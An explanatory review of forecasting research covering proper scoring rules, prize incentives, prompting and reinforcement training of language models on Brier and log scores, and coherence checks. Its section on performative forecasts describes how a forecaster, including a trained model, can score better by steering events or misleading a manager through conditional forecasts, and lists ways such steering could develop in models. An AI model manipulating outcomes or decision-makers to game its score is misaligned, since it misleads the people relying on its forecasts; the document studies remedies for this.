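Beta scores let a designer choose where accuracy counts most. Imagine many officials, each of whom will act if the forecast is above a personal threshold q. An official who fails to act before the event loses 1 − q, and one who acts for nothing loses q. The score adds up these losses over all thresholds, with a weight w(q) on each:

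- if the event happens, the loss is the integral of (1 − q)w(q) from f to 1;
- if it does not, the loss is the integral of q·w(q) from 0 to f.

If the real chance is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)q from acting and p(1 − q) from waiting, so acting has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above q. An honest forecast leads every official to the choice with the lower expected loss, so any positive weighting gives a proper score. Equal weights give half the Brier score. Weights of 1/(q(1 − q)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1, give the log score. Beta scores take the weights from a beta distribution, with w(q) proportional to q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1). Beta(8,8) concentrates the weight around 50%, and Beta(2,8) puts most of it on low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%.

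### Paying people, and the trouble with prizes

When people are paid by a proper score, those who care only about maximizing their expected payment do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. A cautious person may instead answer 50% every time, because the Brier score is then 0.25 whatever happens. An analyst who expects to be blamed for failing to predict an attack has a reason to overstate its probability.

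Forecasters are also rarely paid by score outside laboratories, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Most real contests rank people by score and reward only those at the top. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, for example, earned their title and a paid trip to a conference.

A prize based on rank can make exaggeration the better strategy. Suppose two forecasters compete for the better score on a single question, and one believes the event has an 80% chance but expects her rival to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead means she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of the prize to 80%, although it worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225.

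Some competitors do reason this way. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball games explained that he had modelled his competitors' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Forecasting leaderboards for language models can favour exaggeration too, because the developers who choose the models' settings want to win.

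Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if a fixed rule picks the winner from the forecasts and outcomes. They use a lottery instead. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance of the prize. The one with the better score then gains half the difference between their scores, and the other loses the same amount. In the example, the woman would estimate her chance of winning at 50.5% if she reports 80% and at 49.4% if she reports 95%. Because there is only one prize, a cautious person and a gambler both want the highest chance of winning it.

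On a single question, the lottery picks a winner almost at random. For many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize then approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. The simpler-looking method of dividing each person's score by the sum of everyone's scores would again destroy the incentive to forecast honestly, because that sum can depend on whether the event happens.

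### Telling a model about the score

It is easy to tell a model that its forecast will be judged by a proper score. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried this as one of 37 variations on a plain prompt, using four models and 100 questions. The Brier score was 0.006 worse than with the plain prompt. It was also 0.006 worse when the prompt offered the model a tip, and 0.004 worse when it described high personal stakes. None of these differences was statistically significant.

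The estimate has a 95% margin of about ±0.01, so the scoring prompt might have improved the Brier score by 0.004 at most. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently. Still, there is good reason to expect little improvement, because the proof that a scoring rule is proper applies to a forecaster who gains from a better score. These models gained nothing, since their weights stayed the same whatever they answered. The prompt moved their forecasts slightly further from 50%, increasing the average distance from 13.4 to 14.8 percentage points, but this did not make them more accurate.

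### Training a model on the score

Training is different because the score changes the model. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times. The training program scores each answer and subtracts the group's average from each score. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

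Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, giving 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the forecasts earn −0.36, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.09, an average of −0.215. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the 60% and 70% answers, which scored above average, and the reasoning that led to them. If the event had not happened, the 40% and 50% answers would have become more likely. It is hard to tell from a single outcome whether 60% was right, but over many questions with similar evidence, these adjustments cancel out only when the forecasts match how often such events happen.

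*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early use of the negative Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model. When the model failed to give a readable probability, one version of the training applied the maximum penalty of 1, and a softer version applied 0.25, the same penalty as for an answer of 50%. Even under the softer version, a well-calibrated forecaster can't lower its expected penalty by giving no answer, because the expected penalty for honestly reporting a probability p is p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25.

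Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters in training, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The team includes Tetlock and Satopää, who had both worked on the bias, information and noise model. The team trained five versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different score, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from news events, and tested each version on 965 other questions. One question asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026, and came with summaries of ten news articles published by early December 2025. The model could not search for more information.

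The researchers used the same data, number of training steps and number of answers per question for every score. They took five answers to each test question and scored them all. The table reports calibration error, averaged over ten bins of forecasts, and discrimination, measured as the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Tokens per answer |
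|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Every reward improved the Brier score significantly. The Brier and log rewards improved it by about 0.02, which is large compared with the differences between good forecasters, but their gains differed by only 0.0005. Beta(8,8) helped least. That seems natural, since it puts little weight on errors far from 50%, and only 28.5% of the events in the question set happened, so many good forecasts should be low.

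Turtel and colleagues also estimated how much of each improvement came from less bias, less noise and more information. The figures are percentages of the original model's Brier score, and a negative number means the component got worse.

| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Log | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
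| Spherical | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

For all five rewards, the largest part of the gain came from reducing bias. The trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original one, and 27% of the events in the training questions had happened, nearly the same share as in the test. A fitted correction like the one for Cleo's forecasts might have achieved some of this without training, but it would not have changed discrimination. The rise in discrimination from 0.725 to 0.751 with the Brier reward is therefore better evidence that training taught the model something about the events. Xu and colleagues call for a direct comparison between training on a proper score and correcting the forecasts afterwards, with the same data, model and computing budget.

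The models trained with the Brier and log rewards reached almost the same score in different ways. The Brier-trained model drew more information from the articles, and the log-trained model gave steadier answers. This difference could matter in practice, because combining several answers removes much of the noise anyway. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

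This contrast may not be reliable. The main comparison used one training run per reward, and results can vary between runs with different random choices. When Turtel and colleagues ran the log and Brier rewards three more times each, the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and average discrimination was identical. The Brier-trained models again showed more information and more noise, so that difference seems more reliable than the ranking. But in the main runs, the Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much per answer as the log-trained one. Its extra information may have come from longer reasoning, whatever caused the extra length. The researchers also used the same training settings for every reward, and each reward might do better with settings chosen for it.

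A model that searches for its own evidence can improve in two ways, by finding better articles or by drawing better probabilities from them. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 events from Polymarket. It forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, using only articles available at the time. Training lowered its Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores aren't comparable with the ones above because they add the squared errors for every possible answer, and many of the questions had more than two.

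Ye and colleagues then gave the articles that the original and trained models had found to several models that could not search. All of them forecast better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the original and trained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. It also did better by 0.035 with no articles, so it had partly learned how to answer when it had little information. The reward improved the search, but most of the gain came from how the model arrived at a probability.

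### How dividing rewards by their spread causes overconfidence

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Turtel et al. and Ye et al. both left out the division, which puts the rewards for different questions on a similar scale. Dividing does little harm in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, but it can undo the incentive that a proper score gives to report honest probabilities.

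Suppose an event has a real chance of 70%, and half the model's answers are 70% and half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% answers score 0.04 above the group's average, and if it does not, they score 0.16 below it. Their expected score relative to the group's average is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly makes them less likely. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. After dividing by the standard deviation, the 90% answers receive +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Their expected reward is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes them more likely. The division removes the information about how badly each answer missed and leaves only which answers came closer, so exaggeration is rewarded for the same reason as when human forecasters compete for a prize.

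Ye and colleagues derive the target probability that training pushes the model toward. With large groups, each outcome's target is proportional to its real chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when it occurs. Here the ratio of yes to no is 0.7/0.04 to 0.3/0.16, which gives a target of 90% instead of 70%. If the model's answers move up to an even mix of 85% and 95%, the target rises to about 95%. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also make the probabilities more even or shift probability from one outcome to another.

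In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) ran a simulation with known probabilities and the log score as the reward. Standard GRPO pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest available. Calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was almost the same either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

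Ye and colleagues found the same pattern for real events. With the division, both the Brier score and the log score got steadily worse during training, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. Mainly, its calibration got worse, because its probabilities were too extreme.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Everything so far assumes that the forecast has no effect on the event. The mathematician John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956, in an early paper on scoring rules. The condition holds for earthquakes, but a published forecast of a bank run can lead customers to withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers another way. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

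Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability p for an event, the event's chance of happening becomes 0.2 + 0.4p. Announcing 0% makes the chance 20%, and announcing 100% makes it 60%. The only announcement that matches the chance it creates is p = 1/3, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.4p.

The Brier score rewards a different announcement. Putting the new chance into the formula for the expected score gives

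(0.2 + 0.4p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.4p)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p²

This is lowest at p = 0. The forecaster gets 0.200 if she announces 0% and 0.222 if she accurately announces one third. Yet after she announces 0%, the event happens 20% of the time. A forecaster who can influence the event can improve her score by making it more predictable, and here that gain outweighs the penalty for announcing an inaccurate probability. The log score makes announcing 0% far too risky, but the best announcement is still not an honest one. It is about 18%, and the event then happens about 27% of the time.

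Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect the events they predict. They show that for every strictly proper score there are situations in which the report with the best expected score is inaccurate, even though an accurate report exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the report with the best expected score is almost never accurate.

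They also show that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the best report is off by at most half the event's sensitivity to the forecast. The sensitivity in the example is 0.4, so the limit is 20 percentage points, which the example reaches. If a forecast can move the chance of an event by only two points in total, as seems likely for most questions on a forecasting website, the error is at most one point.

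For yes-or-no events, a designer can choose a score that makes the error as small as they like, but Oesterheld and colleagues found that every such score makes the stakes exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. A person might earn millions for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and a model trained on the score could learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper score can reduce the error below a certain level.

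Another remedy is to keep the scoring rule but stop the forecaster from taking her own influence on the outcome into account. A developer can do this by repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts. In the example, announcing a forecast of 20% makes the chance 28%. The retrained model then forecasts 28%, which makes the chance 31.2%, and the forecasts eventually settle at one third. Prediction markets come close to the same result if each trader is too small to move the price much.

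However, accuracy is not always enough. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if made. Repeated retraining would end at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above 60%. Both final forecasts would be accurate and have the same expected Brier score, but the bank's customers would much prefer one of them.

A decision-maker can often avoid the problem by asking for conditional forecasts. If a forecast of Covid cases matters only because it may lead the government to impose restrictions, the forecaster can give one probability with restrictions and another without them. But this gives the forecaster a new way to mislead, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B a 25% chance, and a manager will choose whichever has the higher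 forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses A and she expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she says 20% for A and 25% for B, the manager chooses B, so her false forecast for A is never tested and she expects a better score of about 0.19.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes having two or more forecasters compete, with each receiving its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the manager to the more predictable project, everyone's own score improves equally, so nobody gains. Honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, and the manager can pick the better project. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the real probabilities. In simulations with small neural networks, training with this score prevented steering and removed it from networks that had already learned it, but Hudson had not tested it on real data.

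Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability. With enough similar cases, the person who pays the forecaster can estimate the variance of the outcomes and subtract it from the score. What remains is an estimate of (p − f)², which is lowest for accurate forecasts even when they affect events. In the first example, a forecaster who kept announcing 0% would lose her advantage once the event had happened in about 20 of 100 cases. The correction doesn't work for a one-off event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also carry out audits.

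The language models in the training experiments could not influence the events they forecast, because those events were already over. Hudson lists several ways steering could still develop. A model might compare possible announcements and choose the one with the best expected score, or market competition might favour systems whose forecasts happen to make events easier to predict. A model trained only on past events could also behave differently once it had evidence that people would act on its forecasts.

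## Superforecasters' habits given to models as instructions

Describing the scoring rule in a prompt did not make models forecast better, but a prompt can also give advice on how to forecast. The advice that helped people in the Good Judgment Project is short and mostly common sense. If it also works on models, it would be one of the easiest ways to improve their forecasts.

### What an hour of training teaches people

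Suppose the question is whether a coalition government will fall before the end of the year. A trained forecaster starts with the base rate, which is how often coalition governments fall within a year. She compares other reference classes, such as governments with equally small majorities, which may give a different rate. She breaks the question into two parts, whether one party will leave and whether the others will fail to replace it. Once she leans towards an answer, she looks for reasons to expect the opposite. Finally, she averages several estimates instead of trusting the first.

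Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, measured the effect of this kind of training over the tournament's four years. The tutorial had two versions in the first year. One covered comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, statistical models and common biases, and the other taught people to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions. Both versions worked about equally well. The project later merged them and added advice on politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want. The table gives average Brier scores, halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1.

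| Tournament year | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% to 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

This was a randomized comparison, although it leaves out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer.

It is less clear which part of the tutorial helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used for each forecast, and the forecasts based on comparison classes were the most accurate. But this link may not be causal, because the forecasters chose what to tick. Post-mortems look harmful in the same data, probably because people write them after a bad forecast.

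Trained people also forecast more often, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year, while untrained people made 1.9. The tournament scored every day that a question was open, so the scoring rewarded people who kept revising. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the gain in the first and third years to these extra forecasts. A prompt that asks for a single forecast cannot reproduce that part.

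### The same advice in a prompt

The main test on language models is an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, whose team includes Tetlock and Mellers. It compared a plain prompt, which asked only for a probability, with 37 others, most of which added a sentence or two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. The models could not search, and they ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely token at every step. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

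The table shows how the Brier score changed with the prompts closest to human training and with the two prompts that worsened it most. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Habit | What the prompt asked for | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | The number of 100 similar cases in which the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Base rates | The historical frequency first, then an adjustment | −0.011 |
| Reference classes | Estimates for several classes, weighted by relevance | −0.004 |
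| The opposite | Reasons for and against | −0.009 |
| The opposite | Two stories from a year ahead, one with the event and one without | −0.008 |
| Breaking down | A probability for each period before the deadline | −0.008 |
| Breaking down | The event split into parts | +0.007 |
| Breaking down | Estimates of the main components, then combined | +0.008 |
| Several estimates | Three answers, then the most consistent one | +0.009 |
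| Persona | Forecasting as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | A starting probability, updated on each piece of information | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Five candidate answers, then the most promising one | +0.033 |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant in the main analysis. The first prompt's result, which the researchers call frequency-based reasoning, has a p-value of about 0.01 on its own, but correcting for lucky results among the 37 prompts raises it to 0.128. (The published table gives 0.774, apparently because the researchers applied the correction twice.) For the prompt that puts the base rate first, the correction raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.25. A simpler analysis, also planned in advance, found significant gains for both prompts and for one that asked the model to state a general principle first. However, it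 counts four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence, which makes the gains look more certain than they are.

The prompts' average forecasts may explain some of these differences. The models' forecasts averaged 45.3% with the plain prompt. The six prompts with the lowest averages, including both base-rate prompts, all scored better than the plain one, and the five with the highest averages all scored worse. If the models leaned towards yes, as those in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* did, any wording that lowered their forecasts would tend to help. In that case, the base-rate prompts may have done little more than reduce a bias, which a formula fitted to past outcomes could also do.

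The Bayesian prompt also moved forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt, to an average distance of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. Distance from 50% does not by itself explain the worse scores, because a request for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts about as far as "propose, evaluate, select" did (17.2 and 17.5 points) but improved the score by 0.011. "Propose, evaluate, select" also differs from what people are taught, because the model picks one of its five estimates instead of averaging them.

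### Longer prompts and personas

A one-sentence prompt conveys much less than an hour's tutorial, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same questions with 18 longer prompts, and added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The prompt that combined the promising advice from research on people improved the score by 0.009, with a 95% interval from a gain of about 0.020 to a loss of 0.002. Combining the two base-rate prompts improved the score by only 0.004, less than either had alone, so luck probably contributed to the gains in the first experiment. Including the reasoning models made little difference to the findings.

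The one significant effect was again harmful. It came from a prompt in which superforecasters instructed the model to give the odds of the event, list two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement is true, and then make an overall judgment. The prompt worsened the score by 0.023, and the forecasts made with it averaged 50%, which fits the pattern in the first experiment.

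Giving a model a persona has helped no more than giving it instructions. A longer superforecaster persona improved the score by 0.002. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), the typical error of GPT-4o's macroeconomic forecasts differed by 0.01 percentage points with and without detailed personas (p = 0.31). Those were forecasts of quantities, but the comparison is large, with 5,000 forecasts made without personas.

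In an experiment reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), people consulted one of two versions of GPT-4-Turbo before forecasting. One was instructed to act as a superforecaster and the other to give noisy advice. People who used the superforecaster version did not forecast significantly better than those who used the noisy one, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a benefit.

Role-play can make forecasts less accurate, however. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models news articles about questions from Metaculus. In one prompt, Lu told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked what might move the forecast up or down. In another, Lu asked for a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question, set on the day it resolved. Nearly every model did worse with the script, and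 the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. Lu did not try a prompt without role-play, so the experiment doesn't show whether calling the model a superforecaster helped.

### Was the test too small?

Training improved people's Brier scores by 0.01 to 0.025. In the first prompt experiment, each estimated gain had a standard error of about 0.0055, and after correction for comparing 37 prompts, a gain had to be roughly 0.016 to count as significant. A real gain of 0.01, as in the tournament's third year, would have reached significance only about one time in seven, and a gain of 0.02 about three times in four.

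The experiment is therefore good evidence that no single sentence of instruction improves these models' forecasts as much as the tutorial improved people's in its best year, but it is only weak evidence against a gain of 0.01. The frequency prompt's estimated gain is about 6% of the models' average score, the same proportional improvement that training gave people in the third year.

If the experiment was just too small, a larger one should find similar gains from the base-rate prompts. With about 240 questions, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.01, provided the researchers chose a single prompt in advance. But low statistical power cannot explain why some of the advice clearly did harm.

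### Advice the models already know

The short persona, which called the models superforecasters, raised their forecasts' average distance from 50% from 13.4 to 17.1 percentage points but left their score unchanged. This counts against the explanation that the prompts did little because the advice was already in the models' training data. It almost certainly was, since books and articles on superforecasting are easy to find, but if that were the reason, a reminder should have left the forecasts nearly unchanged.

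A model may also have learned the advice without applying it. The plain prompt called for only a number, which left the model little room to use what it had learned, so a reminder to consider base rates could still help. The reminder should help less with a reasoning model, which works through the question before answering anyway. The experiments with o1 and o1-mini showed no clear difference of this kind, but the effects were so small that a difference would have been hard to detect.

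### Reciting a procedure and carrying it out

The models in the prompt experiment had no search engine, so when told to start from a base rate they couldn't look one up as a person could, and had to recall one or make one up. A model can easily write that such events happen "about 20% of the time" without having counted anything. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian prompt went wrong in a similar way, with the models imitating the look of an update without doing the reasoning.

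If this explanation is right, instructions should do most harm when they require many steps, and the same advice should help once something forces the model to carry out each step properly. The harm done by the Bayesian prompt and the one with conditional odds fits the first prediction. Other results are also consistent with the explanation. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Google's PaLM 2 was prompted with several superforecasting strategies and did not consistently beat a prediction market of Google employees. It tended to predict that events would not happen, whatever it was told to consider. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) used a prompt that instructed models to weigh reasons for and against and to think like a superforecaster. When the models also received recent news, they sometimes forecast worse because they gave too much weight to the latest reports or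 to rumours.

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, provide the best evidence for the second half. Their system, AuditForecast, turns "base rate first, then adjust" into a fixed procedure:

1. The model chooses a way to calculate a starting probability, searches for the data it needs, and runs code to get the number. For a share price, this is usually a formula based on how much the price tends to move.
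2. It looks for developments that the calculation leaves out, such as a ceasefire, and merges or drops any that overlap.
3. It decides how far each development should move the odds, and a program does the arithmetic.

The researchers compared AuditForecast with an ordinary agent that used the same model, searched the web, weighed the evidence in prose and then gave a probability. The questions resolved in April and May 2026, after the forecasts were made. There were 831 questions for the two GPT models and 709 for Gemini. Each cell gives the ordinary agent's Brier score, then AuditForecast's.

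| Model | Polymarket | Kalshi | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.134, 0.123 | 0.103, 0.087 | 0.127, 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.139, 0.127 | 0.128, 0.107 | 0.122, 0.121 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 0.160, 0.142 | 0.170, 0.128 | 0.167, 0.132 |

The procedure did better in all nine comparisons, and most of the gains are as large as those from training people. GPT-5.4's largest gain is less solid than it looks, because about a tenth of the FutureX questions account for more than half of it. The benefit also depended on the subject. With GPT-5.4, the score on Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions improved from 0.160 to 0.126, while the score on its sports questions hardly changed. This makes sense if the procedure helps by giving the model something to calculate, but entertainment questions on Kalshi also improved a good deal.

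AuditForecast gives the model instructions on how to proceed, but it also changes what the model searches for and lets it calculate, so its success doesn't show that the original instruction would have worked if the models had followed it. Cao and colleagues tried removing parts of the procedure. When the model weighed the same developments in prose instead of leaving the arithmetic to a program, the score worsened from 0.076 to 0.082, but this test had only 37 events.

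Even a fixed procedure does not ensure good judgment at each step. Cao and colleagues had another language model review the forecasts of share prices. It rated 73% of the adjustments as going in the right direction, and found that GPT-5.4 overstated the importance of developments far more often than it understated their importance. News of a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in the market before April 22. GPT-5.4 adjusted for it in only about half of its forecasts for that day, although its search summaries often mentioned the news.

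### Training people mostly reduces noise

Satopää and colleagues found that training helped people mainly by making their forecasts less noisy. According to the website Commoncog's account of an early version of the analysis, training reduced noise but did not reduce bias or add information. Starting from the base rate could reduce noise because it keeps a forecaster near the usual frequency unless she has a good reason to move.

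A language model at a temperature of 0 gives nearly the same answer every time, but that answer can still be off for reasons unrelated to the event, such as an odd phrase in the question. In Satopää and colleagues' model, such errors are also noise. A good prompt could have reduced this noise, which would have improved the Brier score.

The comparison with human training suggests two predictions that researchers could test at ordinary sampling temperatures. If good instructions reduce noise in models, repeated answers to the same question should agree more closely. The benefit should also shrink when a user averages many answers, because averaging removes some of the same error. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Schoenegger and colleagues collected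 only one answer per model for each prompt and question, so their data cannot show whether these predictions hold. But someone who already averages ten runs probably has less to gain from a better prompt than someone who relies on one.

### When an agent should reason at all

Most of the advice asks a forecaster to think more, but sometimes a simple calculation does as well. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, compared several methods on 16 sets of ForecastBench questions. For a data series, the simplest method counts how often the series rose over past periods of the same length and adjusts the result slightly. Its average Brier score was 0.1841. A program that chose a method for each question, using rules fitted to earlier sets, scored 0.1839, and an imitation of the AIA Forecaster with five agents and a supervisor scored 0.2054.

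The best method depended on the source of the question. On armed-conflict questions in one set, the counted base rate scored 0.111 and the imitation 0.154 (lower is better). On Polymarket questions, where the imitation could use the market price, the imitation did better by 0.017 to 0.021. The agents in Wang's imitation were fixed programs without a live language model. The experiment therefore shows that a counted base rate is hard to beat on some questions, but not how well a real model would have reasoned about them.

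More reasoning can also make a model's probabilities worse. In *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of decisions in 13 domains, Qwen3.8-27B chose the right answer 70.2% of the time without reasoning and 75.6% of the time when allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. These were general decision tasks, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of events.

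Cao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning GPT-5.4 used to forecast 90 Polymarket questions. With little reasoning, the ordinary agent became much less accurate, while AuditForecast stayed fairly steady. Extra reasoning seems to help an agent that judges everything in prose more than one that starts with a calculated probability.

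## Whether probabilities fit together and move with the evidence

Scoring a forecast means waiting for the outcome, which may take years, but some mistakes are visible immediately. If someone gives a central bank a 62% chance of cutting its interest rate and a 45% chance of not cutting it, at least one of those probabilities is wrong, because they add up to more than 100%. The rules of probability also limit how far a forecast should move when news arrives.

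### What coherence requires

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. The probabilities of an event and its negation must therefore sum to 1, and so must the probabilities of three or more outcomes if exactly one of them must happen. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so "the bank cuts rates and its governor resigns" can't be more probable than "the governor resigns".

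The classic argument for obeying these rules is that a forecaster who breaks them can be made to lose money. Suppose the forecaster above treats her probabilities as fair prices. She pays 62 cents for a ticket worth one euro if the bank cuts rates, and 45 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it doesn't. She has spent €1.07 and will get back €1 whether or not the bank cuts rates. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. It states that a bettor can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if they are incoherent. The largest profit a bettor could guarantee is therefore a measure of incoherence, and calculating it doesn't require knowing any outcomes.

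### How people's probabilities fail to add up

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly selected death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, given separately, added up to 73%.

Tversky and Koehler explained this with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description A brings to mind some support, s(A), and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Unpacking a description into its parts reminds people of cases they had overlooked, so the total support rises. The formula also implies that people's probabilities for two competing descriptions sum to 1, and that the sum exceeds 1 only with three or more. Following the usual advice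 to break a question into parts can therefore inflate the total probability.

Incoherence can also help identify weaker forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues showed in 2013 how to do this with a few extra questions about related events. They adjusted each person's answers until they were coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average. It also helped with people who write 50% to mean they have no idea.

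### Testing models for coherence

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on eight models, asking each question separately. They measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market where mistakes near 0% and 100% cost more. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%, the bettor can guarantee a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers set as the limit for passing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also sum to ten points away from 100%, but allow a profit of nearly 0.06. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs, and failed as often as that when the second question only reworded the first.

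The researchers then compared inconsistency with Brier scores across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly. The last row gives the same comparison for errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
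| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Conditional probabilities may be the best guide because they require a model to work out how one event affects another. The overall score predicts accuracy only a little better than the knowledge test does, so much of the link may simply be that stronger models do better at both. (A second measure of inconsistency did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.)

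In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer link in 15 newer models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about 14 related events for the next day, each in a separate session. In one bad case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40% to a small fall, 38% to a small rise and 82% to one or the other. The two parts add up to 78%, which is less than the whole and the opposite of the human error.

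Incoherence here is the size of the largest adjustment to any single probability needed to make the whole set coherent. It averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings by incoherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual stock returns in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

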